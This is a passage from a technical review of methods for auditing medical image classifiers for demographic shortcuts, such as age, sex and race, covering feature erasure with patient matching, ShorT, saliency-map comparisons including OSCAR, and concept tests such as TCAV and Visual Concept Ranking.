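Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, shows why the choice of matching variables matters. Sharma used ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the NIH, with one image per patient. The sample included 1,496 patients with cardiomegaly, averaging 50.9 years of age, and 8,000 with no finding, averaging 46.3. The three foundation models were RAD-DINO and two sizes of DINOv2. Positive numbers in the table are losses of AUC:

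| Model | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.0017 (18 of 20 pairings) | −0.0005 (5 of 20) |
| DINOv2, smaller | 0.026 | 0.0059 (20 of 20) | 0.0000 (8 of 20) |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.023 | 0.0080 (20 of 20) | 0.0002 (12 of 20) |

The counts in brackets show how many pairings had an excess loss. After age matching, a small loss remained in nearly every pairing. The sick and healthy patients could still differ in sex, which probes recovered from these features with an AUC of at least 0.99. Matching on sex as well removed the remaining loss. This excluded only two of the 1,496 pairs, so a smaller sample cannot explain the change. An auditor who matched only on age would have attributed the remaining loss to an overlap between cardiomegaly and ageing.

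Sharma concludes that the classifiers used sex as a shortcut in addition to age. The evidence is strongest for the larger DINOv2 model, where matching on sex reduced the excess by 0.0078. For RAD-DINO, the change was only 0.0022, smaller than the errors the test can make. The sex effect is small in every model, as Kim and colleagues also found on MIMIC-CXR.

The same thing happened with glaucoma on ODIR-5K. With RETFound's features, an excess of 0.008 remained after matching on age, but it fell to 0.0003 after matching on both age and sex. An auditor should therefore match on every attribute that the erasure removes.

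### How reliable the verdict is

To test the method on a known shortcut, Sharma kept the ODIR-5K glaucoma eyes but chose younger healthy patients for comparison, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's performance drop on all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess drop after age matching barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, so matching had removed the added confounding as intended.

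Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the sick patients' features along the age direction, so that disease made any patient's features resemble those of an older patient. In the cardiomegaly data, the excess under age and sex matching was 0.010 with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and 0.024 with a shift of half a standard deviation. Without a planted shift, the excess was about zero.

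The test also wrongly detected an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2, and in none with RETFound, when Sharma created labels that depended on age only through a shortcut. The false excesses reached 0.005 AUC, so Sharma treats smaller excesses as inconclusive.

That limit is based on false alarms and is a poor guide to how large an overlap the test can miss. On ODIR-5K, a planted shift of half a standard deviation raised the performance loss across all patients by 0.103 but the excess by only 0.008, because the classifier rebuilt most of the lost signal from other features. If the same proportion held for the real glaucoma performance loss of 0.022, an overlap that explained all of it would produce an excess of about 0.002, too small to detect. In another trial, Sharma created an overlap by defining the disease label by position along the age direction, and the test found no excess.

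The test was more sensitive on the chest X-rays, where a planted shift of a quarter of a standard deviation increased the performance drop from erasure by 0.025 across all patients and the excess by 0.010. If overlap explained the larger DINOv2 model's entire drop of 0.023 for cardiomegaly, the excess should therefore be about 0.009. It was 0.0002, so a shortcut is the better explanation. This assumes that a real overlap would lie along the erased direction, as the planted one did, which is the easiest case to detect. For glaucoma on ODIR-5K, the lack of an excess is much weaker evidence of a shortcut.

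Sharma does not always label results consistently. The larger DINOv2 model's cardiomegaly result showed an excess in 12 of 20 pairings, which is inconclusive under the paper's decision rule, but Sharma classes it as a shortcut. Erasure also lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012, and the loss disappeared after age matching. Sharma calls this pattern a shortcut for effusion but says the models did not depend on age for cataract. The two cases differ partly in degree, because the models still detected cataract with AUCs of 0.955 to 0.961 in age-matched eyes, compared with 0.968 to 0.973 in all eyes.

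Whether a shortcut in Sharma's sense is harmful depends on where a hospital uses the model. A glaucoma model that uses age may do well where the disease becomes more common with age as it did in the training data, although healthy older patients may still get false alarms. It will do worse where the relationship between age and glaucoma is different.

The experiments covered only age and sex. Neither retinal collection records ethnicity, and Sharma did not test race on the chest X-rays. An auditor with race labels could remove a race direction and match patients on race, but might find too few pairs in small groups. Matching on age and sex does not control for hospital or scanner.

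Linear erasure left nonlinear traces of age, much as it had left traces of sex and race in the study by Kim and colleagues. After erasure on ODIR-5K, linear probes on RETFound features could not tell patients aged 60 or over from younger ones. A small neural network still could, with an AUC of 0.715 after projection and 0.721 after LEACE, compared with 0.722 before erasure. *ShortKit-ML*, which describes a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical image features, also notes that directions associated with bias can persist after this kind of projection. A nonlinear classifier trained on the features after erasure could therefore still use age.

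### Training on deliberately skewed data

An auditor who can train new models can build a shortcut into the training data and test whether the models use it. Jabbour and colleagues, whose experiment with Medicaid patients appears above, did this with age as a shortcut for diagnosing heart failure. They used X-rays of 1,296 Michigan hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. At least two clinicians had judged the cause of each case from the patient's chart and X-rays, so the labels did not depend on software reading a report.

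The researchers chose training patients so that heart failure was disproportionately common among those aged 63 or over, then tested two networks on patients without this skew. The first, trained in the usual way, reached an AUC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). The second was initially trained to recognise pneumonia, using data without the skew. The researchers then froze all but its final layer and trained that layer on the same skewed heart-failure data. This network reached an AUC of 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

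The final layer has about a thousand weights, compared with millions in the rest of the network, so the second model could adapt less to the skew. It could still have used age if its frozen features encoded age. Part of the improvement may also have come from the additional training on pneumonia. The confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Experiments of this kind show how vulnerable a network design is to a shortcut, but not whether a finished model has learned one, because the skew in that model's training data may be much weaker than in the experiment.

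### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown and colleagues' method, called ShorT, tests the effect of encoding on unfairness by training many versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees. If the versions that encode age more strongly also have larger age gaps in their error rates, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. The researchers add a second prediction layer for age to the diagnostic network and change the shared layers in proportion to

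−(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age).

Here L_disease and L_age are the errors in predicting disease and age, and ∇ gives the direction in which each error increases fastest. A positive λ trains the shared layers to encode age, a negative λ trains them to discard it, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary diagnostic model.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect effusion in the NIH collection, using five random starts for each of 25 values of λ, and fitted a linear probe to each network to predict age. Probes on the ordinary diagnostic models predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

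The test measures a model's fairness by fitting curves that show how its chances of detecting an effusion and of giving a false alarm change with the patient's age. The average steepness of the two curves, s, is called separation. Over a decade of age, the odds change by a factor of about e^(10s), so a separation of 0.02 means a change of about 22%. The test then calculates the rank correlation, across models, between the error in predicting age and separation. A negative correlation means that models that encode less information about age are fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

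In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older than those without, and the correlation was −0.224 (p = 0.016). When the researchers removed patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was 0.116 and no longer significant, and the average AUC barely changed, from 0.882 in the original data to 0.883.

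These experiments also show that how well a model encodes age is a poor predictor of how much it relies on age. Brown and colleagues compared models from the balanced and widened datasets that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The odds changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the widened data.

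Sharma reached a similar conclusion about effusion in the same NIH collection, but kept the features fixed and measured AUC, whereas Brown and colleagues retrained whole networks and measured error rates. In both studies, the dependence on age largely disappeared once age no longer predicted the disease, which makes an age shortcut the most likely explanation.

Brown and colleagues also used ShorT to find a shortcut involving race. They trained cardiomegaly models on CheXpert and varied how strongly the models encoded whether a patient was Black or White. Models that encoded race more strongly had larger racial gaps in their error rates (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). Some versions were as accurate as the ordinary model but had smaller gaps.

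A test on skin photographs gave a less clear result. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other conditions, and the model's ability to detect acne varied strongly with age. The correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause of the unfairness. Other possible causes are that acne may look different in older patients or that their labels may be less accurate. But −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result does not rule one out.

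The p-values depend partly on how many models the researchers trained, and with enough models even a very weak correlation would be statistically significant. The correlation also does not measure how much harm a shortcut does. ShorT needs interventions that change the encoding of the demographic signal over a wide range, and enough patients in each group to measure error rates reliably. Because it retrains the model many times, its result applies to the training procedure and dataset, not to a single trained model.

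The race result can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing race information barely changed diagnostic AUC, because a model can shift one group's scores, and so its error rates, with almost no effect on AUC. For example, Glocker and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to predict race and sex along with disease. Its AUC for effusion was the same as the ordinary model's, at 0.91 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. But the share of effusions it detected fell from 79% to 74% in Black patients and rose from 84% to 86% in White patients.

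This comparison used one threshold per model and does not appear to have been repeated with new random starts, so some of the change could be chance. Still, it shows why an auditor who erases race from a model's features should compare each group's error rates, as well as the AUC, before and after.

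## Locating the signal with saliency and attention maps

Saliency maps showed that COVID-19 detectors used lettering on the X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders as shortcuts. A demographic signal is harder to locate because it is often spread across the whole image and people cannot see it. Since 2025, a group at King's College London has approached this problem by comparing a diagnostic model's saliency maps with those of a model that predicts sex or race.

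### Three ways to make a map

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a gradient-based method called Expected Gradients. It compares the image with reference images and takes gradients at blends of the two, because a very confident network may hardly react to small changes in the image itself. The credit for pixel i of image x is

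φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ],

where f is the model's output, x′ is a randomly chosen reference image, α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend, and E is the average over many draws. The credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the references.

Suppose a model's output is 2 × (brightness of pixel A) + 3 × (brightness of pixel B). Pixel A has a brightness of 0.9 in the image and averages 0.4 across the reference images, so its credit is 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1. Pixel B's brightness equals its reference average, so its credit is zero, even though the output is more sensitive to B. The choice of references therefore matters in a demographic audit. If an auditor compares a woman's X-ray only with other women's, features that women share will get little credit, and a sex shortcut might not show up on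 the map. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as references and got similar maps when they took references from a different dataset.

An auditor can use such a map to tell how much certain pixels contributed to the difference from the references, but not which property of those pixels mattered.

Grad-CAM, another gradient-based method, uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to different patterns. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels together and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse because, in ResNet50, a standard network design, that layer divides a 224 × 224 image into only 7 × 7 positions.

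Occlusion tests the model more directly. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes the procedure for a lung cancer detector, which involves covering one region of the scan, recording the change in the cancer score, moving the cover by a fixed step and repeating. This takes a lot of computing, since moving a 16-pixel square across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8 pixels requires 729 runs of the model for a single map.

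An occlusion map shows how much the model's score changes when a region of the image is hidden. Part of the change may come from the cover itself, since the model was not trained on X-rays with blank squares. Occlusion can also miss information that appears in several places. In the 2022 race study, for example, removing any one of nine squares barely affected the prediction.

Attention maps show the weights that a model uses to combine parts of an image, as in the slide models above. A vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches, computes such weights in every layer:

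O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Each patch has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the matches between one patch's query and all the keys into weights that sum to 1, and the output O contains the weighted averages of the values. A high weight shows that the layer took much of its information from a patch, but later layers may not use that information. In the skin study, for example, removing the heavily weighted epidermis lowered the AUC by only about 0.05.

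### Text markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups published COVID-19 detectors trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Their network reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. A second network, trained on the Valencia images, fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset, although its own positive and negative X-rays came from the same region.

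The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. The style of the letters differed between the sources.

To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score more than the letters did, but four raised the negative image's score more.

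Shoulders also tended to appear higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the predicted probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%, a large change in odds but not enough to change the diagnosis. The three results come from individual images, so they show that the network responded to these features but not how often the features determined the diagnosis.

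Coarse maps can hide small cues like these. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same model also picked out monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The number of images matters too. Joseph Janizek, a lead author of the work by DeGrave and colleagues, says in an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

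Testing at a new hospital exposed the letters because they differed between hospitals, but it might not expose a demographic shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to predict sex, which reached AUCs of at least 0.98 both on the sources they were trained on and on the others. If COVID-19 were more common in men at every hospital, a model that used sex as a shortcut would still benefit from it at a new hospital.

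### Comparing a disease map with a sex or race map

DeGrave and colleagues could see the text marker, cut it out and paste it into another image, but an auditor can't do this with a signal that has no visible form. A map of such a signal may assign a little importance to every region, or it may highlight the lungs and look reassuring.

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with brain MRI scans, where they at first found no consistent pattern by eye. The scans were of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, and came from a research collection called ADNI. Networks could predict both sex and race from them, although only 17 people in the race test were Black.

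The researchers trained a baseline disease model on data with similar proportions of each group in the training and test sets. They then trained biased models on skewed data in which, for example, most people with one diagnosis were men and most with the other were women. They tested these models on data with the opposite skew. Performance dropped clearly with the sex skews and less with the race skew, which was milder because there were few Black participants.

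To find where the shortcut lay, they made a Grad-CAM map for each test scan and aligned it with an atlas that divides the brain into regions. They ranked the regions by average importance in each scan, then averaged the ranks over all scans. This gave one list of ranks r for each model, from which they calculated two differences:

B = r(biased) − r(baseline),

P = r(sex or race) − r(baseline).

B shows which regions gained or lost importance because of the skewed training. P shows which regions matter more, or less, for predicting sex or race than for diagnosing the disease. If the biased model uses a demographic shortcut, the two should correlate:

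| Skew in the training data | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first dataset | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second dataset | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 (p = 0.41) |

These correlations look stronger than they are because both differences subtract the same baseline. If the three lists were unrelated and each had variance v, B and P would each have variance 2v and their covariance would be v, so they would correlate at v / 2v = 0.5 without any shortcut. The correlation of 0.85 is well above that level, 0.59 is only slightly above it, and 0.32 is below it.

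Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to account for the shared baseline. For the sex skews, only the first dataset gave significant results, and it did so with both networks. The race result for SwinTransformer was also significant, but its correlation was only 0.08, so it may have been significant because it was unusually low. The study gives good evidence that one sex skew drew the disease model towards regions that predict sex, but little evidence of the same effect for race.

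Map quality also differed between the networks. The researchers kept only the one-eighth of patches with the most credit, added other patches at random and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The prediction held about 95% of the time for ResNet50 and 79% for SwinTransformer, so they drew their brain maps from ResNet50 alone.

### OSCAR

The group turned this comparison into a general test called OSCAR, described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (December 2025). It has four steps:

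1. Take the model under audit and train two more. The baseline makes the same diagnosis but learns from data in which the disease is about equally common in both groups. The attribute model predicts sex, or another attribute, from the baseline's training images.

2. Make a saliency map from each model for every test image. Divide the maps into regions, using a grid, the image's own edges or an anatomical atlas, and rank the regions by average importance.

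3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one list per model.

4. Remove from the audited model's list and the attribute model's list whatever a linear regression on the baseline's list can predict, then correlate what remains.

The result is a partial correlation. If T, S and B stand for the audited, attribute and baseline lists, and r for the ordinary correlation between two of them, it equals

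ρ = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)).

If the audited and attribute lists correlate at 0.6 with each other and each at 0.7 with the baseline, ρ is only 0.22, because most of their agreement comes from features that any model of these images would use. Unlike the subtraction in the earlier study, this formula gives about zero when the three lists are unrelated.

The researchers tested OSCAR on three datasets with planted skews. In the CheXpert training set, 9,950 of the 10,000 images showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The partial correlations, over different ways of dividing the images, were:

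| Images | Label and attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | Hair colour and gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Effusion and sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain MRI (ADNI) | Alzheimer's disease and sex | 0.89 | not tested |

They then added exceptions to the rule, such as men with effusion, until these made up 40% of the training images. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose, and the partial correlation fell, reaching about zero on CheXpert. This is the best evidence for the method because the correlation changed with the strength of a known shortcut.

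It also suggests that OSCAR could miss a weak shortcut. With 40% exceptions, 60% of the women in the training set still had effusion, compared with 40% of the men. That 20-percentage-point difference is larger than many in real data. In MIMIC-CXR, for instance, effusion rates for Black and White patients differed by 11 points. A correlation near zero therefore does not rule out a shortcut learned from a difference of typical size.

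By contrast, a linear probe on CheXpert recovered sex from ResNet50's features almost equally well after the most skewed training (AUC 0.92) and after balanced training (0.91), even though the model's reliance on sex had changed. Removing the direction the probe had found barely affected the predictions, although the skewed training had visibly damaged the model. A model can therefore pass a one-direction erasure test and still rely on sex.

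The method's p-values are probably too small. The researchers shuffled the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce an equally strong correlation. This test treats the regions as independent, but a Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 has only 49 distinct positions, which the software stretches over as many as 256 regions, so neighbouring regions are bound to have similar ranks. The lists were fairly stable when the researchers retrained all three models from different random starts.

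OSCAR can also split the partial correlation into a contribution from each region. A region contributes positively if the audited and attribute models both rank it higher than the regression predicts, or both rank it lower. On the face images, the largest contributions came from the lower part of the face. On the chest X-rays, they were scattered, and the researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be partly responsible.

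To test whether these regions mattered, the researchers reduced their weight inside the trained network and increased the weight of regions linked to the task. With ResNet50, accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 21% to 75% on faces but only from 26% to 30% on chest X-rays. With InceptionV3, worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 35% to 33%. The regional map was thus a good guide only when the signal was local.

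### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Because OSCAR takes the median over all images, it can miss a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the partial correlation separately for each image. To measure evidence for the disease itself, it also calculates a second partial correlation, between the audited model and the baseline after removing what the attribute model explains. The first correlation gives each image a shortcut map, and the second gives it a task map. An algorithm sorts these pairs of maps into recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments, and an image can belong partly to several.

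One study deliberately added shortcuts to five datasets. In the CheXpert training set, sex was correlated with effusion, and 90% of the images fit that correlation. The shortcut patterns concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the task patterns covered the lungs. For some patterns, the ten most typical images were all of women, and for others they were all of men.

An auditor could use the patterns to choose which images to inspect. The researchers learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images, then ranked the other half by risk. On CheXpert, the riskiest 20% of images contained 57% of a vision transformer's errors and 40% of ResNet50's. But a simpler ranking, by how weakly each image's map matched the baseline's, captured 61% and 43%. Ranking by the shortcut correlation alone captured 28% and 25%, little better than the 20% expected from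 picking images at random. Weak evidence of disease thus predicted errors better than strong evidence of a shortcut did. This makes the patterns more useful for describing where a shortcut may lie than for finding the patients it affects.

The researchers also covered the eighth of each CheXpert image with the highest shortcut scores, avoiding the main task regions. They measured the largest accuracy gap between the four combinations of sex and diagnosis, which was 37 percentage points for the vision transformer and 41 for ResNet50:

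| Regions covered | Change in gap, vision transformer | Change in gap, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut regions from the patterns | −7.3 | −5.9 |
| Shortcut regions from each image's own map | +3.2 | −11.8 |
| Random regions (control for the patterns) | +23.2 | −5.7 |

For the vision transformer, covering the shortcut regions clearly worked better than covering random ones. For ResNet50, the patterns did no better than chance, but the images' own maps did better. Down-weighting shortcut regions and up-weighting task regions inside the network narrowed the gap by 12.8 points for the vision transformer but by only 0.1 for ResNet50.

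The method worked less well on lymph-node tissue, where the planted shortcut was the hospital. Covering the shortcut regions widened the accuracy gap by 4 to 10 points. The site signature affects the whole tile, so covering an eighth of it removes little of the signature. Both methods also assume that the same grid square shows roughly the same structure in every image, which is reasonable for chests and aligned brain scans but not for tissue tiles.

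### When disease and demographic signs share a region

When two maps agree, the two models give weight to the same places, but they may use different features there. For example, fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient is upright, and breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the same area. In the brain scans, the regions that predicted sex included the inner part of the temporal lobe, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. On CheXpert, the OSCAR maps for the shortcut and for the disease largely overlapped.

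Controlling for the baseline model helps, but the test can still miss a real shortcut or report a false one. Suppose the baseline ranks the lower chest first because it detects fluid there, and a biased model ranks it first because it uses the breast shadow. The two models' lists match, so the partial correlation misses the shortcut. A false report could occur if the men in the skewed training data had more severe effusions than the women. The audited model might then give more weight to the upper lungs for a sound medical reason, and if the upper lungs also help to predict sex, the test would report a shortcut.

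An auditor can separate the two signs only by changing one and leaving the other alone, for example by altering the breast shadow in an X-ray but not the fluid, and checking whether the effusion score changes. To do this, the auditor must already suspect the breast shadow. Blind tests of explanation methods, covered below, examine how well people find a shortcut they haven't been told to look for.

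## Testing concepts that the auditor names

An auditor can run a concept test to find out what a model responds to, and not only where in the image. The auditor names a property, such as a pacemaker, a portable X-ray or the patient's sex, and measures how the diagnostic score changes when the model's features move towards it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Nobody appears to have published such a test of race, sex or insurance on a chest X-ray classifier, and the closest medical evidence comes from skin photographs.

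### How TCAV works

The auditor collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, passes both through the trained network, and records the features at one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images and scaled to length 1. For some concepts, 30 images were enough.

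For each image x in the class under study, the auditor calculates how fast the class score rises as the features move along v:

S(x) = ∇z(h(x)) · v.

Here h(x) stands for the features, z is the class score before conversion to the 0–1 scale, and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the features. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose an auditor tests whether a classifier for enlarged hearts responds to pacemakers. The layer has only two features, the pacemaker vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four images:

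| Image | Gradient of the class score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−3, 1) | −1.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score would still be 0.75 if the last value were −5, although the average effect would then be negative. An auditor should therefore also report the average of S(x), which is 0.475 here.

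The average also gives a rough effect size. If images with and without a pacemaker lie 2 units apart along v, adding a pacemaker would raise the predicted log odds of an enlarged heart by about 0.95, which would increase a predicted probability of 20% to 39%.

A concept vector fitted to two random sets of images can score high by chance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore fit each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Auditors can also compare the scores with those of vectors fitted only to random images.

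To test TCAV where the answer was known, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Each training set had a different rate of wrong captions. The researchers measured how much each network relied on captions by testing its accuracy on pictures without them. TCAV scores closely followed this measure. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge which concept was more important, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

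### Why the scores can be unreliable

In many diagnostic networks, only a linear prediction layer follows the final features. The class score is then w · h(x) + b, and its gradient with respect to h(x) is w for every image. S(x) therefore always equals w · v, so the TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1 unless w · v is zero. If w · v is close to zero, a slightly different random set can switch the score between 0 and 1.

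*α-TCAV* (2026) traces the score's high variance to this all-or-nothing count. Averaging over several random sets, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes, reduces this variance but takes more computation. For a linear prediction layer, reporting w · v itself is simpler and more informative.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV under harder conditions in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known skin structure, such as a pigment network or visible blood vessels. The training images with and without the structure were closely matched on six other structures. TCAV identified the right structure in 11 of the 16 classifiers. With the default settings of Captum, a software library, TCAV failed on all three classifiers tested, and 95.8% of Captum's scores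 were exactly 0 or 1.

The linear last layer explains those extreme scores but not most of the failures, because four of the five classifiers that the researchers' own version of TCAV got wrong were vision transformers, to which that explanation doesn't apply. TCAV's concept rankings also agreed poorly between networks that had the same design but different random starts (average correlation 0.32). In a network trained on scrambled melanoma labels, the largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers. A high score for one concept in one network is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on that concept.

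### Choosing the concepts

An audit needs the attribute itself, its suspected proxies, and some clinical signs for comparison.

*Fairness in Deep Learning* (2019) describes using a protected attribute as the concept. The auditor finds the concept's direction in the model's feature space, then either calculates the derivative of the prediction along that direction or adds the direction to images' features and checks how the predictions change. The paper's example defines a race concept with pictures of dark-skinned people, which would capture skin colour rather than self-reported race. X-rays don't show skin colour, so the auditor has to choose them by the race in patients' records.

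If one set contains Black patients' X-rays and the other contains White patients', the linear classifier is the same as the probe in earlier sections. Its AUC measures how well the model encodes race, and w · v measures how strongly the prediction layer uses the direction the classifier found. Even if w · v is small, the model may use race through other directions, as the models in the OSCAR experiments did with sex.

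The auditor might test proxies such as medical devices, film markers, the X-ray view and, on tissue slides, the stain. Image files often record the view, and pairs of slides cut from the same tissue but stained in different laboratories would isolate the stain. For other concepts, the labels can come from radiologists' reports. *FastCAV* (2025) used software to label the findings mentioned in MIMIC-CXR reports and built concept vectors from those labels. Radiologists may not mention a pacemaker in every report, so some images labelled as having no pacemaker will show one.

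Auditors can check whether the test works by trying it on clinical signs that the model should use. If the test finds that an effusion model does not respond to fluid, then finding no response to race is only weak evidence that the model ignores race. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested clinical signs on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For mild disease, the network also responded to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease, which is consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

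The same paper tested race and gender concepts, but in classifiers of everyday photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball". Such photographs often show people, so these results provide little evidence about X-ray classifiers.

Most chest X-ray studies have measured only whether a network encodes demographic attributes and whether its diagnostic performance differs between groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* did both. Linear classifiers recovered sex (AUC 0.93) and age (0.82) from a network's features more accurately than race, but the gap in diagnostic performance was largest for race, at 8.7 points, compared with 4.1 for age and 1.6 for sex. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is, and disease rates differed much more between racial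 groups than between the sexes. The race gap could therefore arise even if the model ignored race. A concept test would help show whether the model uses race, but it is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on tissue slides.

### Labelling concepts automatically

Collecting examples by hand limits an audit to a few concepts. Models trained on images and their captions can label examples of many more. They convert pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and the list for a picture of an ulcer should be close to the list for the word "ulcer".

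MONET, published in 2024, scores skin images for concepts that an auditor names. Its developers trained it on 105,550 dermatology images paired with text from research articles and textbooks. It compares each image with a phrase that contains the concept and with a neutral phrase. Across 21 concepts that dermatologists had labelled, its average AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for a general-purpose model. MONET's scores are useful across large sets of images but noisy, since in about a quarter of pairs it ranked an image without the concept above an image with it.

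The developers' summary, *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, describes an audit of more than 70,000 skin images in the ISIC collection. The audit found that some concepts were associated with malignancy at one source but not at another. Red images, for instance, were more often malignant at a hospital in Barcelona and more often benign at one in Vienna. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 on images from Vienna and 0.707 on those from Barcelona, where many of its errors were on reddish malignant lesions.

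MONET can also audit a model by finding concepts that are more common in groups of images where the model makes many errors. This needs only the model's outputs, but the concepts it finds may accompany errors without causing them.

### Visual Concept Ranking

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, combined automatic labels with concept vectors. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), applies to models that take both images and text and answer in text. It has four steps:

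1. OpenCLIP, a general image–text model, scores each image for up to 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatology terms.

2. For each concept k, a linear regression predicts these scores from the audited model's features at the end of the prompt. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector vₖ.

3. The method calculates the concept's average effect on the answer "malignant":

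   ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ,

   where aᵢ stands for the features of image i, N is the number of images, and S is the log-probability of the answer, averaged over its word pieces.

4. The method repeats the process on random resamples of the images. It keeps concepts whose average effect differs significantly from zero after a correction for the number tested. For 20,000 concepts, this requires p < 0.0000025.

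Unlike TCAV, VCR keeps the size of each derivative. Its significance test is less strict than the threshold suggests because the resamples reuse the same images, so with enough resamples even a tiny effect could pass. Passing the test shows that an effect is stable in those images, but not that it is large or would recur in others.

The method takes 60 to 90 seconds for a single layer on one graphics card, whether the list holds 500 concepts or 20,000. It needs the model's gradients, so outsiders cannot use it on commercial models that return only answers.

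#### Checks with known answers

Janizek and colleagues first trained models on artificial images with eight pairs of features, such as red or green objects and squares or circles. They varied how strongly each feature predicted the label, then measured the feature's effect on the model's predictions. For OpenFlamingo-4B, an openly available model, VCR scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the pairs. The method failed on the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom).

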